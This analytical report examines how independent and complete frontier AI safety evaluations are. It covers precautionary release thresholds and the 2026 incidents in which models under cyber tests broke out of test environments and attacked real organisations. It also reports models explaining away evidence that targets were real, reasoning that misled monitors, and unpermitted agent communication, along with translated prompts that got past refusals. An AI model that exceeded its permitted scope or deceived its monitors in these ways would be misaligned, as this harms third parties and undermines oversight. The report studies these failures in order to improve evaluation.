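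If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer could assume that it has. Kaur's framework gives a rule for deciding when to do this. Suppose a miss is *L* times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should release the model only if, after testing, the odds of elevated risk are no higher than 1 in *L*. If *L* is 100 and the odds are even before testing, the test results need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, far below the 0.77 in the earlier example. Reaching that limit takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

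OpenAI took a similar approach, without the explicit calculation, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model combined with a web browser and other tools, in July 2025. OpenAI had to decide whether the agent could help novices enough to count as High in biology, a decision it later faced with Astra too. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, and it was worse than the median PhD scientist at correcting laboratory protocols. But when SecureBio gave it ten very difficult questions that required extensive literature searches, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model.

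Biology experts who tried the agent thought that a novice would still need laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even a person with some experience by months. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the threshold, but applied the High safeguards. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any of them looking important.

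A member of OpenAI's staff thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards (Fortune, 2025). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers in *Risky Business*. OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5.

OpenAI used similar reasoning for Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of preliminary tests and experts' assessments. The company monitored Astra wherever the model could act as an agent, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra was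 Critical. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the extra protection by 25 days.

OpenAI's written rules are less cautious than these decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows an internal advisory group to conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold, and to recommend no further action, if the model stays below the cut-offs on the automated tests. The group may ask for more evidence but doesn't have to.

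### Testing during training and watching real use

Most outside testing takes place shortly before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks this is too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he argues that a smart, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. This concern was no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face during a test. Barnett and Thiergart had similarly argued in 2024 that a developer can address the risk of misuse by testing a finished model and deciding not to release it, but that a misaligned model might already have escaped human control by then.

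OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. The company also monitors training runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the precautionary rule to a single training run, which stops unless someone can show that it is safe.

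Testing during training gives evaluators more chances to catch a capability early, but it doesn't make the tests more sensitive. If a procedure can't elicit a skill from the finished model, running it on ten earlier versions probably won't help.

Real use provides far more trials than any test. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that produces harmful output once in a million queries will do so about once a day if it receives a million queries a day. A developer that monitors those queries could notice the harmful output, whereas a test of 100,000 prompts would probably find nothing. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. But this warning comes after the model is in use, when someone may already have received dangerous help. Monitoring also can't cover a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

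### What precaution costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Partly because of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its safeguards on Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. If Astra could help these defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, restricting it also has a downside for security.

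Precaution can also make it harder to persuade others to act. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had passed a biology threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, at what it considers a reasonable cost. But it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. Anthropic expects that one company may be unable to put in place the safeguards for more dangerous capabilities alone. Applying safeguards as a precaution may therefore work for moderately dangerous models but fail for the most dangerous ones.

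If tests can never rule out a dangerous capability, then the rule, taken literally, also requires developers to treat every model as dangerous, including very weak ones. In practice, developers need some evidence that the danger is plausible before they act, and so far that evidence has mostly been test results. OpenAI acted on ChatGPT agent because OpenAI's earlier models had scored close to the threshold, and on Astra because its hacking results jumped.

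### Why positive findings still count

Defenders of testing point out that it can still provide strong evidence of danger. In Kaur's example with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one harmful output in 520 prompts raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, more than a clean result lowers them. A reproducible finding is much stronger evidence of capability. If the procedure would wrongly report success only 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 100.

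OpenAI's final decision on Astra depended on findings like this. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the material in training. The company then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. This demonstrates a real capability, despite any plausible doubts about how well the test elicited Astra's abilities.

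Barnett and Thiergart would keep testing because, in their view, a positive result marks the latest point at which a developer must act. They want outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer. Because tests may understate what a model can do, they also want developers to commit in advance to halt at thresholds well below the dangerous level. On this view, the main reason to add an evaluator is that it might raise an alarm when the others don't.

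## How independent the evaluators of frontier AI are in practice

Published test results rarely show how much evaluators rely on the same tools, data and suppliers, but a series of accidents in 2026 revealed some of this overlap. During cybersecurity tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations' systems. Each developer had at least one of these accidents in a test environment built by the same small company, Irregular.

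These accidents happened because the test environments had live internet access, although Irregular's clients believed the models were confined to simulated networks. Nobody has shown that the tests underrated any model's hacking ability. The accidents still bear on independence because Irregular and its clients all had a chance to notice the open connection, and none of them did for months.

The same environments also produce capability scores. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked for outside targets after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. If a fault made a simulated target unreachable in every client's tests, every model would fail that task, and none of the developers would detect the capability it was meant to measure.

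### Who noticed the breaches, and when

All dates are in 2026. Where a company gave only a month, the delay is a range.

| Case | Event | Noticed | By whom | Made public | Event to noticing | Noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident (Irregular) | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | September | 6–8 months | Up to several weeks |
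| Anthropic, first three incidents (Irregular) | April onwards | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| OpenAI (Irregular) | May, according to press reports | By 29 July | Irregular | 4 August | 8–13 weeks | About a week |
| Meta (Irregular) | May, according to press reports | Late July | Irregular | 5 August | 8–13 weeks | About a week |
| Google (Irregular) | May | Late July | Irregular | 18 September | 8–13 weeks | About 7 weeks |
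| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI's own test) | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | At most 5 days | At most 5 days |
| UK AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | AISI | 4 August | At most 3 days | 7 days |

OpenAI and Meta did not say when their incidents happened. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the Irregular incidents to May, but Anthropic dates its own earliest cases to January and April. If Anthropic's dates are right, models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's environments for roughly six months before anyone noticed.

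Google's case took the longest to become public. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*, Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed its three breaches only after a report in The Wall Street Journal.

### How one discovery led to the others

Most of the July discoveries in the table followed from a single one, although their close dates could suggest that several companies found the problem separately. Hugging Face reported its breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

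Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after seeing signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, and Meta and Google at around the same time.

Irregular ran the environment and worked with all four developers, so it was best placed to notice a problem that affected all of them, but it learned of the open connection from a client. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the connection. Of the breached organisations, Anthropic reached two, and neither had detected the attacks.

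Anthropic missed the incidents partly because it rarely checked its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six incidents, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the attack as real in a transcript full of simulated attacks.

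### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's search was incomplete too. According to its later assessment, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts so that it could publish quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They included an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

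METR did not find this incident, but the incident might have stayed hidden longer if Anthropic had not been preparing to show its records to an outsider. This slightly supports adding evaluators, because preparing for one can make a developer check its own work.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

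Finding the four known cases is weak evidence that there are no others. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number isn't comparable with Anthropic's four, which are cases where a model broke into real systems.

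### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the breaches to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario". The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known real website with the same name. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real site.

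Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is consistent with that, although those runs may not all have been in Irregular's environments. Irregular also says its logs are hard to monitor because existing tools flag most of the attacks that the models are supposed to carry out. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

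The low rate helps explain why no single client noticed. At one incident in 10,000 simulations, a batch of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of containing any, so even a developer that read every transcript would usually have found nothing. Irregular could have pooled the logs from all its clients, which would have given it a much better chance of finding an incident.

The main criticism of Irregular's account is that it omits how many times models attacked real systems. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates the post to 14 August and includes a complaint from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that the post was heavy on "marketing spin" and made several compromises sound like one. Anthropic's report supports his second point, because it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular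 may have meant only the scenario that caused trouble for several clients, but its summary doesn't make that clear.

Irregular was also slow to say who was affected. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had declined to say whether the problem went beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Its August post says that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google did not confirm its breaches for another five weeks. Irregular may have been bound by confidentiality, but its silence left the public with an incomplete list of affected developers.

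Other critics blamed the developers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio found it suspicious that the developers had all discovered the same problem at once. He suggested that it was either a stunt or a sign that they hadn't been paying attention. Irregular warned its clients at about the same time, which is a simpler explanation for the timing, but his complaint about attention is fair. According to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, some specialists think the alarm was exaggerated because the models were only doing what the test told them to do.

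Irregular similarly thinks that its main incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, but after closer study it concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In a re-creation of the conditions, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The environment made the attacks possible, but some models were more likely than others to carry them out.

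Constantin accepts Irregular's claim that the breaches were one issue, and argues that this makes them less alarming, because four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem with a supplier. For the independence of evaluators, however, a common supplier is more worrying than separate failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described an incident in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular says that this incident involved several of its customers, so at least some of the outside hacking tests at different developers were the same test.

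### Two cases without Irregular

The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment, which the models escaped although nobody had left a connection open. OpenAI had far more access to its models than any outside evaluator, but Hugging Face gave the first public warning of the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were responsible, four days after Hugging Face's report and a week after the attack ended.

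Besides METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done. But victims can't be relied on to notice attacks. Hugging Face noticed a large attack on its main systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the smaller attacks on theirs.

UK AISI's incidents did not involve Irregular either. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of a test that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

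AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI detected the problem at most three days after the first event, whereas Irregular and its clients took months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AISI knew that the internet connection was open and had more incidents to notice. But AISI was watching network traffic, a different source of evidence from the transcripts Anthropic sampled. AISI took another six days to tell OpenAI.

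AISI and Irregular are unconnected evaluators that ran separate environments, but both left important limits out of their test instructions. AISI's instructions named the networks that the models could attack, but did not explain what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI considers this a possible cause of the incident. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions did not say which systems were in scope. Programmers working separately have similarly made the same mistakes as each other. AISI has since changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

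### What else evaluators share

Evaluators also use some of the same benchmarks. Several developers use SecureBio's biology questions, and Anthropic's hacking tests have included outside benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic says it works with outside partners partly because they offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone. That is a good reason for a developer to hire Irregular, but when four developers do so, their tests become more alike.

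Evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders because they have too many transcripts for people to read. Claude checked the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search, and METR and Redwood used AI agents for much of their Hugging Face investigation. A model's written reasoning can mislead the grader. In a trial, Anthropic's new monitors that read this reasoning caught two of its first three incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. The same transcript could mislead two evaluators with similar monitors. Anthropic's new real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

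Most outside evaluators reach a model through an access endpoint, a connection the developer controls. Anthropic now wants this to be the only outside connection from a hacking test, unless the test needs the internet. This is a sensible security rule, but it means that a mistake at the endpoint, such as serving an older version of the model or leaving a filter on, could lead every evaluator to underrate the model. The companies' incident reports don't mention a mistake of this kind.

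Some reviewers depend on the developer for nearly all their evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR assessment based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning but would probably not have found a problem that Anthropic had missed.

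Developers also provide important support to their evaluators. Irregular's customers include the companies whose models it tests, and it timed its incident report around their announcements. It has also raised $80 million from the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures. METR uses the free access and computing credits it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. There is no public evidence that this support changed a test result.

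The pool of qualified staff is small too. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, says that Irregular has about 35 employees. One of its founders used to work at Google, whose models Irregular now tests. The same report quotes an AI executive, Sundeep Bhimireddy, who considers Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to do the most advanced security tests.

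METR has investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. If its staff have a mistaken idea of what to look for, they will apply it at every company they evaluate.

The response to the breaches may make evaluators more alike. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices: isolating their environments, checking that each task can be solved, stating what is in scope and monitoring runs as they happen. These practices should prevent a repeat of the known failures, and checking that tasks can be solved should also make capability scores more reliable. But a weakness that the practices don't address could end up in every evaluator's environment.

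### From unnoticed breaches to missed capabilities

The breaches show that outside tests at four developers had a common point of failure, so the tests should not count as four separate checks. It is harder to tell whether the companies missed the problem for related reasons. If Irregular and the four developers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the open connection before July, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time, so the fact that they all did would suggest a common cause. But if each had only a 10% chance, all five would miss it about 59% of the time even without one.

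The lower figure is plausible, given that Anthropic did little to monitor outside evaluations and Irregular found its logs hard to interpret. If weak monitoring was the main problem, each company could have reduced the delay by watching its own tests more closely. But that might not have been enough if the companies were instead relying on the same false assumption, because they would have been looking for the wrong thing.

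The table is also an incomplete sample of breaches, because it can include only those that someone found. The breaches also can't show how often evaluators miss the same dangerous capability, because failing to notice that a test is connected to the internet is a different kind of error from failing to elicit a skill. An evaluator could be prone to one error and not the other.

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own data, so evaluators can disagree even when they share evidence.

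Outsiders can't easily judge which of them was right. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Nobody publishes a comparison of what different evaluators missed on the same models, so it remains unknown how far their errors overlap.

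## Which dangers and models no evaluator tests

Even a full comparison of evaluators' errors would leave out the dangers and models that nobody tests. Finding these gaps means working out who has tested what. There seems to be no public list, so the main evidence comes from the system cards that developers publish alongside new models and from evaluators' own reports.

If a result is missing from these documents, either nobody ran the test or somebody did and kept the result private. Even published results can be split between reports. OpenAI's card for Astra reports that the model averaged 52% on Irregular's tests of evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Sol had scored 51%, so Astra was hardly better at evasion, although it was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

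*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a reporting framework called STREAM to check which details of chemical and biological tests three developers' reports include. These reports were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports probably omit more.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped social impact evaluations with a method that would also work for dangerous capabilities. They collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reporting in seven areas, such as bias and privacy, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the result). Two people independently scored 390 of the items to check consistency.

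A score of 0 can mean either "not tested" or "not disclosed", so Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that companies avoid looking bad on environmental impact by reporting nothing. The researchers left out joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI and METR because biosecurity and similar subjects were outside their scope.

### Who tested what in 2026

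The table below covers tests linked to the release or risk review of particular models. Most entries come from OpenAI's cards for Astra and GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (released in July). "None known" means we know of no test, though one may exist. "Not tested" means the evaluator says it did not run the test.

| Danger | Developers | UK AISI | US CAISI | Specialist evaluators |
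|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Astra: laboratory questions, design tasks. Opus 5: assessed jointly with chemical weapons | None known | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio: Astra, by questions, practical tasks and expert review |
| Chemical weapons | Astra: inferred from biology tests. Opus 5: assessed jointly with biological weapons | None known | None known | None known |
| Hacking | Astra: benchmarks, attacks on hardened software. Opus 5: five benchmarks | Opus 5 and Astra: simulated networks. GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Irregular: Astra, by attacks on real software and simulated targets |
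| Autonomy and AI research | Astra: debugging experiments, writing chip software, training small models | Astra: control over its written reasoning. Not tested: whether it evades monitors in practice | None known | METR: Anthropic's mid-July models, mainly by reviewing evidence |
| Persuasion | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Hacking has the most evaluators in the table, but some of them use the same tests. Three of Anthropic's five benchmarks for Opus 5 also appear in OpenAI's card for Astra. Both developers ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic also ran CyScenarioBench, which Irregular used on Astra.

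Chemical weapons are a less obvious gap because developers usually group them with biological ones. OpenAI lists ten tests in its biological and chemical category, including two that it is retiring, and all ten are about biology. It prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results to rate the whole category. But making a nerve agent takes different skills from growing a virus, so a model could be better at one than the other. AISI does test models for help with chemical attacks, so the gap may be partly in what evaluators publish.

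A developer can also fill a gap by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and that it posed no more risk in this area than the earlier Mythos 5. This saves work, but if Anthropic underestimated the risk from Mythos 5, the comparison could lead it to underestimate the risk from Opus 5 too.

A test may cover only part of a danger. OpenAI tested whether Astra could help an expert design a new pathogen by asking it to predict how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying various mammals' receptors. The data was unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Astra's best version scored 0.45, below the provisional cut-off of 0.75. OpenAI set the cut-off after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts, and acknowledges that choosing one was difficult. The viruses'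 spike proteins had no new mutations, which made the test safer to run but less like real pathogen design.

The persuasion row is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's conclusions about Astra cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. Researchers study how persuasive AI models are, but a study that isn't tied to a release may not affect whether a developer releases a model.

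### Models that nobody has to test

In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a voluntary testing scheme for the most advanced American models. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that officials told developers on 4 August that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that the exemption includes Chinese models. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

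The scheme also has a narrow focus, with tests that measure hacking ability, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House official did not explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The framework may never become public, in which case outsiders couldn't check which dangers it covers.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended light regulation, saying that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His case is stronger for open-weight models in one respect, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

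Evaluators can still test models outside the American scheme. They can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, examine its internals and train it further. This makes the gap relatively easy to fill, but unless the developer cooperates, evaluators can start only after release, when attackers have the model too.

Closed models are harder to test when their developers don't invite outside evaluators. Outsiders can then test only the public product, with its safeguards on. The developer can decline deeper tests, and few of the audit laws passed so far would compel it to accept them. If no outside results are published, the public can't tell whether the developer refused access, the evaluators were busy, or someone kept the results private.

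Evaluators with limited time also tend to focus on the most capable models, as AISI did in its first year. Some developers test their own weaker models. For instance, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 for chemical and biological risk, although it is less capable than Anthropic's larger models in almost every area. A developer with fewer staff might not test its weaker models this way.

Outside evaluators also often miss models in internal use, because they usually test shortly before release. A developer could use a model for months, or never release it, without an outsider testing it. OpenAI restricted Astra's use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol. These checks are useful, but they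 mostly concern the model's propensity to misbehave rather than its capabilities, and OpenAI ran them itself. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is one of the few outside groups able to examine models at this stage.

### Languages other than English

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), Gaikwad argues that the omissions in safety tests are systematic. Developers in a few countries write most safety benchmarks in English, with their own laws and institutions in mind. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the resulting mismatch between the people the tests were written for and the people who use the model.

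The paper responds to claims that automated red-teaming can replace human testers because it finds more vulnerabilities at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts that automation is better at searching a fixed list of harms, but argues that it can't detect when the list is incomplete. His main precedent is cryptography. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that thieves had exploited badly built systems and careless procedures. Almost none of the fraud involved breaking the mathematics, which was what cryptographers had been testing. People with different backgrounds later discovered other kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes.

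To look for a similar gap in AI, Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a second AI model labelled each response safe or unsafe. The experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer.

He discarded the 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. None of the remaining 75 requests produced an unsafe response in English. In each of the five other languages, between five and eight did, for a total of 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts (9.3%). The rate was 19% for requests that came with background material and 4% for the rest.

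Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.13% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are five translations of the same 75 requests, and a request that gets an unsafe response in Hindi may also be more likely to get one in Bengali. Comparing one language at a time with English avoids this problem. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe responses of the five languages. Five requests got an unsafe response in Tagalog but not in English, and none did the reverse. If the two languages were equally risky, all five would fall on the Tagalog side one time in 32, which is weaker evidence but still points to a real difference.

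The size of the difference is less certain. No native speaker checked the labels, and the 24% rate for Yoruba requests with background material rests on six machine-labelled responses. Gaikwad treats his figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references that a real attacker might use. But the labelling model could have mistaken harmless Yoruba for something dangerous, which would make the figures too high. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra or Opus 5 would respond.

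For dangerous capabilities, the finding mainly concerns safeguards. If a model knows how to make a virus, an evaluator can usually discover this by testing a non-refusing version in English. The language gap matters more when a developer relies on refusals to keep that knowledge from attackers.

Gaikwad wants more evaluators from outside the developers' countries. His experiment supports testing in more languages, but it doesn't show that different evaluators are needed, since one person ran it with automated translation and labelling. Local experts might still find harms that no translated list contains. Gaikwad says his view would be hard to defend if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found such harms as often as local evaluators do. Evaluators can add languages to existing tests without waiting for that comparison.

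Developers could instead fix problems as users report them. Gaikwad thinks this has already helped, because translated requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in a 2023 study, compared with 9.3% in a later study. The two studies used different models, so the fall doesn't measure progress directly. He also points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so reports of harm in other languages are less likely to reach developers.

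### Combinations of models and tools

A model that is harmless alone may be dangerous with the right tools or with other models. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator tests one component and draws conclusions about the whole system.

Developers do test some combinations, such as Astra with its helper agents in OpenAI's hacking tests. In one biology test, OpenAI gave Astra access to specialised biological models and asked it to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve over 30 days, but Astra did not reach the cut-off.

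Evaluators cannot test every combination of models, tools and instructions. With 10 models and 20 tools, there are 11,400 ways to combine one model with three tools, and varying the instructions adds more. Evaluators have to choose the combinations an attacker would be most likely to try, and their choice depends on the threat model.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would contact unrelated agents without permission, but acknowledges that these tests did not measure how often agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, communicate with each other. OpenAI had already seen such communication internally.

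New products create further combinations after a model's release. On 29 September OpenAI added information to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The tests that outsiders ran on Astra before its release on 3 September may not cover what it can do as part of an always-on agent.

### Estimating what every evaluator missed

A coverage table can show which dangers no one tested for, but not how much evaluators missed among the dangers they did test for. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate this from the overlap between evaluators' findings. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

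Suppose evaluator A finds 30 distinct dangerous things that a model can do, B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B is equally good at finding everything else, its 20 findings should be 40% of the total, which makes the total 50. In general, if A makes $n_A$ findings, B makes $n_B$, and *m* are common to both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

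The two evaluators have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different things, so an estimated 12 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to 49, with a 95% range reaching about 61. Between 0 and 23 dangerous capabilities could therefore remain unseen. The estimate also depends on correctly judging whether two findings are the same. If three of the 12 matches were in fact different findings, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 67.

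The estimate assumes that the evaluators' misses are independent. If both tend to find the same easy things, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low. Using the covariance from the earlier formula for shared misses, and writing $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the evaluators' sensitivities and *N* for the true total, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{s_A s_B}{s_A s_B + \text{Cov}(A, B)}$$

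For example, suppose a model has 100 dangerous capabilities, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each of two evaluators independently finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 35 findings, and on average 18.5 are on both. The estimated total is about 66, which implies that the evaluators missed roughly 15 capabilities, when they actually missed 48 or 49.

A capability that neither evaluator can detect has no effect on the estimate. If the model also had 40 capabilities that appear only in a language neither evaluator uses, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 66. A third evaluator would help statisticians estimate how far each pair's findings depend on each other, but it couldn't reveal a capability that none of the three can detect.

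The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in written questions and B in practical tasks, their lists may barely overlap even if together they have found nearly everything. SecureBio and Irregular test for different dangers, so their overlap could be zero, in which case the formula would give no estimate. The method is therefore most useful for evaluators who look for the same danger in the same model. If they are more likely to miss the same things than different things, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

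No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to dangerous capabilities found by different AI evaluators. The method needs lists of findings, but evaluators usually publish scores. Hacking tests come closest to producing suitable lists, because each previously unknown flaw is a separate finding. OpenAI and Irregular both found such flaws with Astra, some in browsers. But OpenAI is withholding product names and details while the affected software may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't count how many flaws both found. The two evaluators also attacked different targets, and a flaw can only be on both lists if both had a chance to find it. A trusted body could compare the lists in confidence if the evaluators agreed on some common targets.

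### Ways to divide the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a process for deciding who should write the tests for each danger. The first step is to identify which organisations have the expertise, security clearance, money and model access required. The next is to judge which of those would be quick and independent enough, and whether anyone else could check their work.

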